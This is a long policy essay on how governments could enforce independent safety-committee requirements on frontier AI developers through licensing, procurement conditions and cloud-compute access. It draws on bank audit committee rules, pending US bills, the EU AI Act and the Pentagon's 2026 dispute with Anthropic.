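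The law would need a threshold for which models require a license. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A data center with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

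To apply, a developer would name the members of its safety committee, disclose their shareholdings and other ties to the company, and submit the committee's charter and budget. The agency could also require every applicant to provide records of payments to the members and their families, even if it had no reason to suspect a secret fee. It would check the records and interview the members before deciding.

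Under the license, the developer could release a model only after the committee had seen the full test results and voted to approve it. The developer would have to report a committee vacancy within, say, two business days. If the seat stayed empty for more than 30 days, the agency could halt releases and, unlike an exchange, enforce the halt against the model itself.

Inspectors could check the basic condition in an afternoon by comparing the dates of releases with the dates of votes. Finding out whether the committee had any real influence would take more work. Inspectors would need to compare the test reports the committee received with the originals, and talk to the members and the testing staff without managers present.

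If the developer broke a condition, the agency could suspend its right to release new models without restricting its existing products. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $20 million, so a 30-day suspension would cost $600 million. At the earlier example's 50 percent chance of detection and 90 percent chance of action, the expected loss is $270 million. That is more than the $200 million cost of complying, so the agency would not have to threaten to close the company.

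### Audit committees at banks

The closest working precedent is in banking. A US bank needs a charter from a federal or state agency, and in practice it also needs deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In 1991, more than ten years before Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress required larger insured banks to have audits and audit committees, whether or not their shares were listed. The requirement is in section 36 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, and the FDIC implements it through 12 CFR Part 363, according to National Law Review's *Reminder of Final Rule Adjusting and Indexing Part 363 Thresholds* (2026).

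The committee has much the same authority over the outside auditor as under Rule 10A-3. All its members must be outside directors, meaning people who are not officers or employees of the bank and were not in the previous fiscal year. The other requirements depend on the bank's size, and the FDIC relaxed them on January 1, 2026. Reg Report's *FDIC bumps independent audit reporting threshold to $1 billion; more* (2025) and the accounting firm Grant Thornton give the old and new thresholds:

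| Bank's total assets | Committee before 2026 | Committee since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million to $1 billion | Majority independent of management | Not required by Part 363 |
| $1 billion to $3 billion | All independent | Majority independent |
| $3 billion to $5 billion | All independent, plus extra requirements | Majority independent |
| $5 billion or more | All independent, plus extra requirements | No change |

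The committee must also include members with banking or financial expertise, be able to use its own lawyers, and exclude any large customer of the bank. The FDIC raised the pay limit in its independence test from $100,000 to $120,000, the figure the exchanges use.

When it proposed the changes, the FDIC said that small rural banks might have trouble finding qualified committee members. It also wanted to stop inflation from bringing ever smaller banks under the rule, and will now adjust the asset thresholds every two years. Inflation explains only part of the change. Since 2005, the FDIC had required fully independent committees at banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Consumer prices rose by about two-thirds over the next twenty years, while the threshold rose fivefold.

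Bank regulators have much better access to information than an exchange does. Their examiners can read a bank's books and committee minutes and question its staff, and federal law generally calls for an on-site examination every 12 to 18 months. They also have more penalties to choose from:

| | Rule 10A-3 | Part 363 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Listed companies, with some exemptions | Insured banks with $1 billion or more in assets, listed or not |
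| Who checks | The exchange, largely from public documents and companies' own reports | Government examiners with access to the bank's records |
| If the company can't recruit | Time to correct the defect, but no waivers for individual directors | The regulator can accept fewer independent members at a bank below $5 billion |
| Penalties | Publicity, then delisting | Orders to correct the violation, fines, removal of directors or officers, loss of deposit insurance |

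Losing deposit insurance can force a bank to close, so it is at least as severe as delisting. But Congress softened the effect on depositors by keeping their existing deposits insured for at least six months. Shareholders of a delisted company get no similar protection.

Access to a company's records does not guarantee that regulators will act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review the following month. The bank had also gone about eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they found. An agency overseeing AI developers could likewise fail to make a company fill an empty committee seat, especially if the company was growing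 fast and investors admired it.

### What the bills in Congress would do

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

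Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, is the only one of these bills that would create a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

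Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave more of the work to private organizations. The July version let the Commerce Department intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the department's emergency orders could also restrict a developer's internal use of a model. Trahan's revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that it would add an Office of AI Security and civil penalties for near misses.

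Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that overrode some state laws.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what showing |
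|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator, by withholding approval | None needed from the government at first; the developer has to obtain approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; for emergency orders, a serious and immediate danger |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

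Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement for a board committee in any of the three congressional proposals, and none appears in the published accounts of Anthropic's draft. Congress could add one to the MONITOR Act quite easily, since the regulator could refuse approval to a developer without a proper committee. The powers in the other three proposals depend on how dangerous a model is, so the government could not use them to make a developer fill an empty committee seat.

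Congress could fine the developer instead, but the fines would have to be large. The draft that came before the FRONTIER Act set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For a developer that expected its committee's delays to cost $200 million, paying the fine would be much cheaper.

The July FRONTIER Act offered an indirect route. It required large developers to bring in an auditor to certify that they followed their own published safety frameworks. If a company's framework said that a committee had to approve each release, the auditor would need to check that it had. But the company could avoid this check by leaving the committee out of its framework, and an auditor's certificate would not by itself stop a release.

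The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a way to ban fully automated AI research. It would be a stretch to read the same words as letting CAISI dictate who must sit on a company's board.

### The European Commission's power over the market

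The European Union does not require a license for frontier models, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict them. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

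The Act does not require a safety committee. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks developers to make someone responsible for overseeing how the company manages the most serious risks, and suggests a board committee as one option. Adding a committee requirement to the Act would give the Commission something easy to check, but the Commission would still usually act after a release. A licensing agency could insist on seeing the committee's vote before the release.

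### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI already operates under conditions like those of a license. It began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a company that could raise money from investors more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, oversee charities in their states and could have sued to stop the change. In October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California announced the conditions under which they would not object.

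The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of OpenAI through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, remained a committee of the nonprofit's board. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings as an observer. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

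These terms address some of the weaknesses of an audit committee rule. The committee has authority over releases, and its chair owes no duty to the company's shareholders. But the other members can sit on both boards, so the people who judge whether a release is safe may also discuss the revenue from it in another meeting.

The attorneys general also lack the routine powers of a bank examiner. They had one opportunity to approve or oppose the restructuring. If OpenAI left a committee seat empty today, they could object and go to court, but they have no license to suspend and no staff who regularly inspect the committee's work. Nor would such conditions apply to a developer that did not begin as a charity, such as Anthropic, which has always been a for-profit company.

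### Private verifiers with a government license

A government could also license private bodies to check developers instead of doing all the checking itself. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies then choose among these regulators, which compete on quality and price.

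California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, applied this idea to AI models. The state would approve private organizations to certify them. Certification would be voluntary, and developers who obtained it would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could withdraw approval from an organization that, for example, lost its independence from the companies it checked.

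The idea has become more popular since then. Bureau of AI reports that California's governor recently signed one bill creating independent verification organizations and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks were good enough. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

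This design is the closest to a stock exchange, and a verifier could enforce a safety committee requirement with little difficulty. It would check the members' independence before certifying the developer, sit in on some meetings, and withdraw the certificate if the committee no longer met the requirement. Trahan's office argued in an FAQ on the June draft that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. They could probably also hire AI specialists more easily.

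But verifiers would have far fewer customers than exchanges do. If ten developers needed certificates and five verifiers shared the work equally, each would have two customers, and refusing one would cost it half its revenue. Even Nasdaq, with thousands of customers, approved all 55 offerings it had identified as risky, and a verifier would find it even harder to refuse.

The government could reduce this pressure by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common fund. It would also have to inspect the verifiers' work and publish its findings. If a private verifier's refusal could keep a developer out of the market, a government agency should review the refusal before it takes effect, because the Constitution limits what private enforcers can do. The July FRONTIER Act avoided most of that problem by leaving emergency orders to the Commerce Department.

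### Objections to licensing

Critics worry that the largest developers would end up controlling the agency that licenses them. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, partly to keep competitors out. AI companies know more about their models than any official does, and an agency would probably hire from them and lose staff to them. Neely points out that companies tend to propose tests they can pass. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

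That letter warns of the risk but also answers the objection, because its signers still want a stronger regulator. A committee condition is also harder to capture than a technical standard, because outsiders can see whether a seat is empty, but few can judge whether a company properly tested a model's ability to design a virus. Congress could make the agency publish its decisions, and it could let states enforce the rules too. Trahan's office proposed shared enforcement in June so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

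Licensing could also keep small companies out of the market. An audit committee costs a rural bank more, relative to its size, than it costs JPMorgan Chase, and the FDIC relaxed its thresholds partly for that reason. Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers. Three committee members at $300,000 each would cost $900,000 a year, very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The July FRONTIER Act based its higher tiers on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI over the previous 36 months, so the strictest duties would fall on the biggest spenders.

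The threshold would need regular updating, as the FDIC's did. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, and better training methods will let companies build dangerous models with fewer operations. The same limit could therefore cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

A slow agency could do more damage than an expensive one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have a real effect only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

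Suppose an agency has three review teams and each review takes 60 days. It can finish about 18 reviews a year. If developers submit 30 models in a year, about 12 will still be waiting at the end. Under a licensing system, those models stay off the market, including any that would have improved medical research or computer security. If a missed deadline counts as approval, all of them go on sale without a complete review.

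Congress could let the agency charge fees to hire more reviewers, as the Food and Drug Administration has done with drug companies since 1992. It could also separate the committee condition from the review of each model. The agency would approve the committee once and then need only a record of its vote, which would take minutes to check. This system could be useful before the agency was able to test every model itself, though it would not show that a model was safe.

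Some developers would argue that licensing violates their freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for a mathematician who needed an export license to post encryption software online. The panel objected to the officials' wide discretion and the lack of prompt court review. The full court later withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules.

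Courts have also allowed some limits on software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but held that the government could regulate what the program did. A licensing law would be easier to defend on this basis if it targeted a model's dangerous abilities, set clear criteria and deadlines, and gave developers quick access to a court. A developer would have the strongest argument against such a law if it wanted to release its model's weights for free, which looks more like publishing than selling a service does.

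### Licensing against the six tests

Developers would need a license more than companies need a stock listing. A company that can't list can raise money privately, but a developer without a license would have no legal way to release its model in the United States. It could move abroad, but Congress could write the law so that it would still need a license to sell to American customers. The main gap is models with weights published by foreign developers, because Americans could download them whatever the agency decided.

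An agency with a bank examiner's powers could also detect violations that an exchange would miss, such as hidden payments or test results that never reached the committee. It would still struggle to tell whether members were persuaded by the evidence or deferred to the chief executive. Its penalties could range from a public warning or short suspension to, in the worst cases, loss of the license.

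Licensing does less to supervise the gatekeeper. The SEC oversees the exchanges, but no regulator would oversee the licensing agency. A rejected developer would sue, so courts could overturn the agency's refusals. They would be much less likely to review a mistaken approval, since the public might not know about the problem. All three congressional proposals also place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire. A president could press for leniency toward a favored company or use a license to punish a critic. An independent inspector who reported to Congress on both approvals and refusals would help.

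The harm to other people depends on what the agency suspends. A halt on new releases mostly costs the developer money. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses already use could hurt thousands of customers who did nothing wrong, so the agency should do that only when the model is dangerous, not because of a committee vacancy.

A licensing agency could act faster than an exchange because a model would stay off the market until its developer met the conditions. However, most of the SAFE AI Act draft would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately. A developer that kept up Anthropic's 2025 pace of four models in 180 days would release about twelve more before the main requirements applied.

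## Government procurement as the enforcement point

The federal government could require safety committees without licensing the whole industry if agencies bought AI models only from developers whose committees met the requirement. A developer that didn't want a committee could stay in business but would lose its federal customers. Like a license, the condition could apply to developers whose shares aren't listed on an exchange, and agencies could add it to their next contracts without waiting for a new regulator.

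### How a purchasing condition works

Agencies have several tools for holding a supplier to a condition:

| Tool | How it works | Use for a safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | An official must find a supplier fit to perform before awarding a contract | Exclude a developer that has no committee |
| Contract clause | The supplier promises to meet a requirement for as long as the contract lasts | Require the committee's vote on each model supplied |
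| Certification | The supplier states formally that it complies | Make the developer vouch for its members' independence |
| Audit | The agency inspects records that the contract opens to it | Compare the committee's votes with the release dates |
| Termination | The agency ends the contract because of a breach, or because it no longer wants the product | Stop buying when the committee stops working |
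| Suspension and debarment | An official bars the supplier from new federal contracts | Keep out a developer that lied or repeatedly broke the clause |
| False Claims Act | The supplier pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties | Deter false certifications |

Agencies would enforce the requirement mainly through the contract clause and the certification. The clause would have to list the records the agency could see, because the government's audit rights are narrower when it buys commercial products. Suspension usually lasts no more than a year and debarment no more than three years, but both apply across the executive branch. Agencies may use them only to protect the government, not to punish a supplier, so a single vacancy on the committee would rarely justify either.

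The False Claims Act would help with violations that an exchange can't see. An employee who knows about a false certification can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Suppose agencies pay $40 million for a model after its developer certifies that its committee approved the model, when the chief executive had actually overruled the committee. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the developer would owe three times that, or $120 million, plus penalties, and the employee could receive $18 million to $36 million. The developer would argue that the agencies got a working model and lost much less.

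The developer could also argue that the committee didn't matter to the sale. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that tolerated empty committee seats would therefore weaken both its own legal case and the developer's reason to comply.

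### When Congress would have to act

An agency can usually set conditions that relate to the quality of what it buys, so it could probably require a committee at the developer to approve the models the agency uses. It would have more trouble requiring the committee to approve every model the developer releases.

Presidents have based broader conditions on a 1949 law, the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets them set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed President Carter to make contractors follow limits on wages and prices, since these might lower the government's costs. But in 2022 and 2023, three appeals courts sided with challengers to President Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. Appeals courts later disagreed about whether Biden could raise the minimum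 wage for contractors' workers.

A company-wide safety committee requirement looks more like the vaccine rule for federal contractors than a product specification. A president could argue that a careful developer supplies more reliable models, but a statute would be much more likely than an executive order to survive a court challenge. It would also last longer, because a new president can revoke an executive order. President Trump revoked Biden's minimum wage order for federal contractors in March 2025, two months after taking office.

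### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

The Defense Department already makes contractors prove that they manage cybersecurity well, through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. It created the program because it had mostly taken contractors' word for their security. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, scored its own security at 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and later paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

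The certification has three levels, depending on how sensitive the contractor's information is:

| Level | Security requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The same 110 and 24 more | Defense Department assessors, every three years, after an outside firm has certified Level 2 |

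At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. Contractors choose and pay the private firms that do the outside assessments, which gives those firms a reason to be lenient. The department limits this by having a separate body accredit the firms and by barring individual assessors from judging a company they recently helped prepare.

The department began putting the requirement into contracts on November 10, 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments. Its rule scheduled outside assessments at Level 2 for November 2026, Level 3 for November 2027 and full application for November 2028. Congress had told the department in December 2019 to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors, so the process will have taken almost nine years. The audit committee requirement took no more than 27 months to reach most listed companies.

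A contractor can win work before it meets every Level 2 requirement if it scores at least 88 out of 110 points and its remaining gaps are less serious. It has 180 days from receiving this conditional status to close them.

| | Audit committee at a listed company | Level 2 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | One independent member, if the company lists through an IPO | 88 points and no serious gap |
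| Time to meet the rest | One year | 180 days |
| Time to fix a later defect | At least 180 days for one empty seat at Nasdaq | No standard period |
| After a missed deadline | Delisting begins, but trading usually continues until a panel decides | Conditional status ends, and the company can't win new contracts at that level |

The department's approach is stricter in a sensible way, because it decides in advance which defects can be fixed later. An agency buying AI could likewise require that the committee have the power to block a release before the contract begins, and perhaps allow its written complaints procedure to follow later. But 180 days would still be too long to leave a committee seat vacant.

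The certification requirement also exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. An AI rule should not copy this exemption, because developers sell much the same models to agencies as to everyone else, and a similar exemption could excuse most of them.

### What agencies demand of AI developers now

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the president, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. In one, OMB requires agencies to test and monitor AI used in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. In the other, on purchasing, it tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and to stop suppliers from using nonpublic government data to train commercial models without permission.

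President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" added a condition on the models themselves by limiting agencies to buying language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's December 2025 guidance directs agencies to collect documents from suppliers, including the acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and requires a way for users to report bad outputs. If a developer breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer the cost of removing the model.

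The order shows that a purchasing condition can affect how a developer builds its product, and it includes a penalty and a cure period. None of these documents requires a board safety committee. OMB could add one to the list of things agencies ask about, but agencies would need a firmer legal basis to reject a developer for not having one.

The Defense Department has used its contracts to loosen developers' safety limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole government, proposed a similar term for the agencies that buy through it.

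### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Defense Department gave the company a security clearance after vetting it for 18 months. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop all its limits on military use. Anthropic agreed to drop all but its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it thought Claude was not reliable enough.

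Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential.

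Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The law firm Mayer Brown's bulletin *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company.

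The department could simply have bought from another company, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Amodei had offered several times to help the department switch.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It has won one case and lost the other:

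| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the department, by two to one |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law covers adversaries who might sabotage a system | Yes, because the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
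| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. The official whose memo justified the designation had also undermined the department's case by writing to Amodei a day later, on March 4, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She held that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business, though the department remained free to choose another supplier.

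Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, was more concerned with future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each version through training, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions", but in his view the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

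Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and sabotage, and that a supplier openly enforcing its contract was doing neither. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern that the majority's reading turns ordinary license terms into security risks. Her view better fits the law's language about sabotage and malicious functions, although Katsas had a fair point that a military commander needs a model to work whatever its maker's motives.

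The second designation therefore still stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

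### A condition that a safety committee could break

The dispute shows that officials can use purchasing power to oppose a safety limit as easily as to support one. Suppose Anthropic had a safety committee with the final say, and the committee decided that Claude should not control weapons. The company could not obey the committee and sign a contract that allowed any lawful use. If the committee held back a new version that the department wanted, the department might call the decision a supply chain risk under the majority's reading of the 2018 law.

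The government could require a developer to have a committee as a condition of purchase, and then penalize the developer for following the committee's decisions. Congress could prevent this by stating that a good-faith decision of the committee is never a breach of a federal contract or grounds for excluding the developer from future ones.

Developers may also keep quiet about their disagreements with the government, a possibility that Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* raises for defense contractors in general. This would be a particular problem for safety committees, because outsiders can best judge a committee's independence when it says no to someone powerful.

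### How much the government's business is worth

Federal AI contracts are small compared with the developers' other sales. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's two-year agreement could bring in about $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February 2026. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the share would be 0.2 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI each initially offered civilian agencies a year of access for $1.

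The threat to Anthropic was much larger because it extended to the government's other suppliers. The company told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions. The revenue figure is Anthropic's own estimate, made in a lawsuit where it had to show harm, but the government did not rebut it.

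These figures make a big difference in the earlier model of compliance, in which a safety committee costs the developer $200 million. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a 90 percent chance of action, the access has to be worth more than about $444 million to make compliance worthwhile:

| What the developer would lose | Value | Expected loss | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defense agreement | $200 million | $90 million | No |
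| Federal and contractor business together | $2 billion | $900 million | Yes |

The first row is generous to the government, since it counts all the revenue as profit.

Most of the leverage thus came from the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which Lin found illegal. The Justice Department had conceded that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors may still be more cautious than the law requires. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that they consider whether to drop Anthropic's products completely.

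Congress could lawfully extend this leverage to contractors' work outside their government contracts. In 2018 it barred agencies from contracting with companies that relied on equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, even if they used it only for work unrelated to the government. A similar law could bar federal contractors from using AI from developers that lack a proper safety committee. The government spent about $755 billion on contracts in fiscal 2024, so very few large developers could give up federal contractors as customers.

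Even a large threat may not be enough if the developer cares about more than money. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms although it expected to lose billions. Investors were not deterred for long either, as the company's private fundraising in May and its IPO in November both went ahead while the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. Lin's injunction had blocked the broader bans by then, so the fundraising doesn't show how investors would have reacted to the full threat. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still warned investors about the Pentagon in its IPO filing.

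### When the government needs the developer

Procurement is weakest on the first of the six tests for a gatekeeper, which is that the developer must need what the gatekeeper controls. A developer can replace a $100 million contract, but the government may not be able to replace the developer's model. In April 2026, weeks after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

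If Anthropic had left a safety committee seat empty that month, an agency would have had to choose between enforcing the condition and using the model to find flaws in its own software. It would probably have granted a waiver. Each waiver would make the next threat less believable, and under *Escobar* it could weaken the government's case if it sued over a false certification. An agency could avoid some of this by keeping the model it already had and refusing only to buy new versions. It could also keep a second supplier ready, as OMB's advice against dependence implies.

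Procurement is much better at detecting violations. A contract can give the agency access to the committee's records, and employees have a financial reason to report a false certification. An agency also has a wider range of penalties than an exchange, from a warning to canceling the contract to debarment.

Courts supervise government purchasing, but they are slow. The department set a 180-day deadline to remove Anthropic's products, and the appeals court took more than six months to rule. In ordinary cases, competitors can help supervise purchasing, because a company that loses a contract can complain to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. A rival that had paid for a proper committee would have good reason to object if an agency chose a developer without one. After the award, though, GAO generally leaves contract enforcement to the agency.

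Ending one contract mostly harms the developer and the agency's own staff, but wider bans harm more people. Trade associations told Lin that their members, who had no part in the dispute, were canceling contracts and redesigning products because Claude was built into their work.

An agency can stop ordering a model the same day it decides to, but this stops only its own use of the model. If a developer released a dangerous model without its committee's approval, the government could refuse to buy it while everyone else continued to use it.

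## Access to cloud computing as the enforcement point

A developer can do without federal contracts, but it needs huge numbers of specialized chips to train a frontier model and to answer its customers' questions. Several developers rent most of those chips from data-center companies, known as compute providers. Congress could forbid these providers from serving a large developer that lacked a proper safety committee. Providers would then enforce the committee requirement as exchanges do for audit committees, and they would control computing capacity that the developer uses all day.

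Few companies can supply computing on this scale, so the government would have only a handful of gatekeepers to supervise. Their data centers are also easy to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a frontier-scale site uses too much land and electricity to go undetected by satellites and power-grid monitoring.

### How a provider would enforce the rule

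Under such a law, a developer would need a certificate from a government agency before it could rent more than a set amount of computing. The agency would check the safety committee before issuing one, as it would for a license. After that:

1. The provider confirms that the certificate is valid and that the customer is the company named on it.
2. The provider records how much computing the developer uses and reports the total to the agency.
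3. If a committee member leaves, the developer tells the agency and the provider within two business days.
4. If the seat is still empty after 30 days, the agency orders the provider to block new training.
5. If the developer still doesn't comply, the provider reduces its capacity or, as a last resort, ends the service.

Providers can measure use with a simple formula, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes for audits of cloud companies:

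computing used = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

In the earlier licensing example, 100,000 chips reached the July FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. This would happen if each chip had a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second and ran at 40 percent of that speed. The cloud provider already knows most of these numbers because it bills by the chip and the hour.

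### Where the idea came from

Banks have to identify their customers, find out who really owns them and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. They were partly concerned about Chinese companies renting chips that American law stopped them from buying. They also wanted the government to know who was training the most powerful models in the United States. Renting gives a regulator more control than selling does, because a provider can cut off access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip once it has gone abroad.

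Egan and Heim's list of information for providers to collect includes the names of a customer's directors, senior managers and ultimate owners. A provider would therefore already have the names of everyone on a board safety committee. They also suggested that providers could check whether a customer followed safe development practices, if the government made those practices mandatory. That check could easily include proof of a safety committee.

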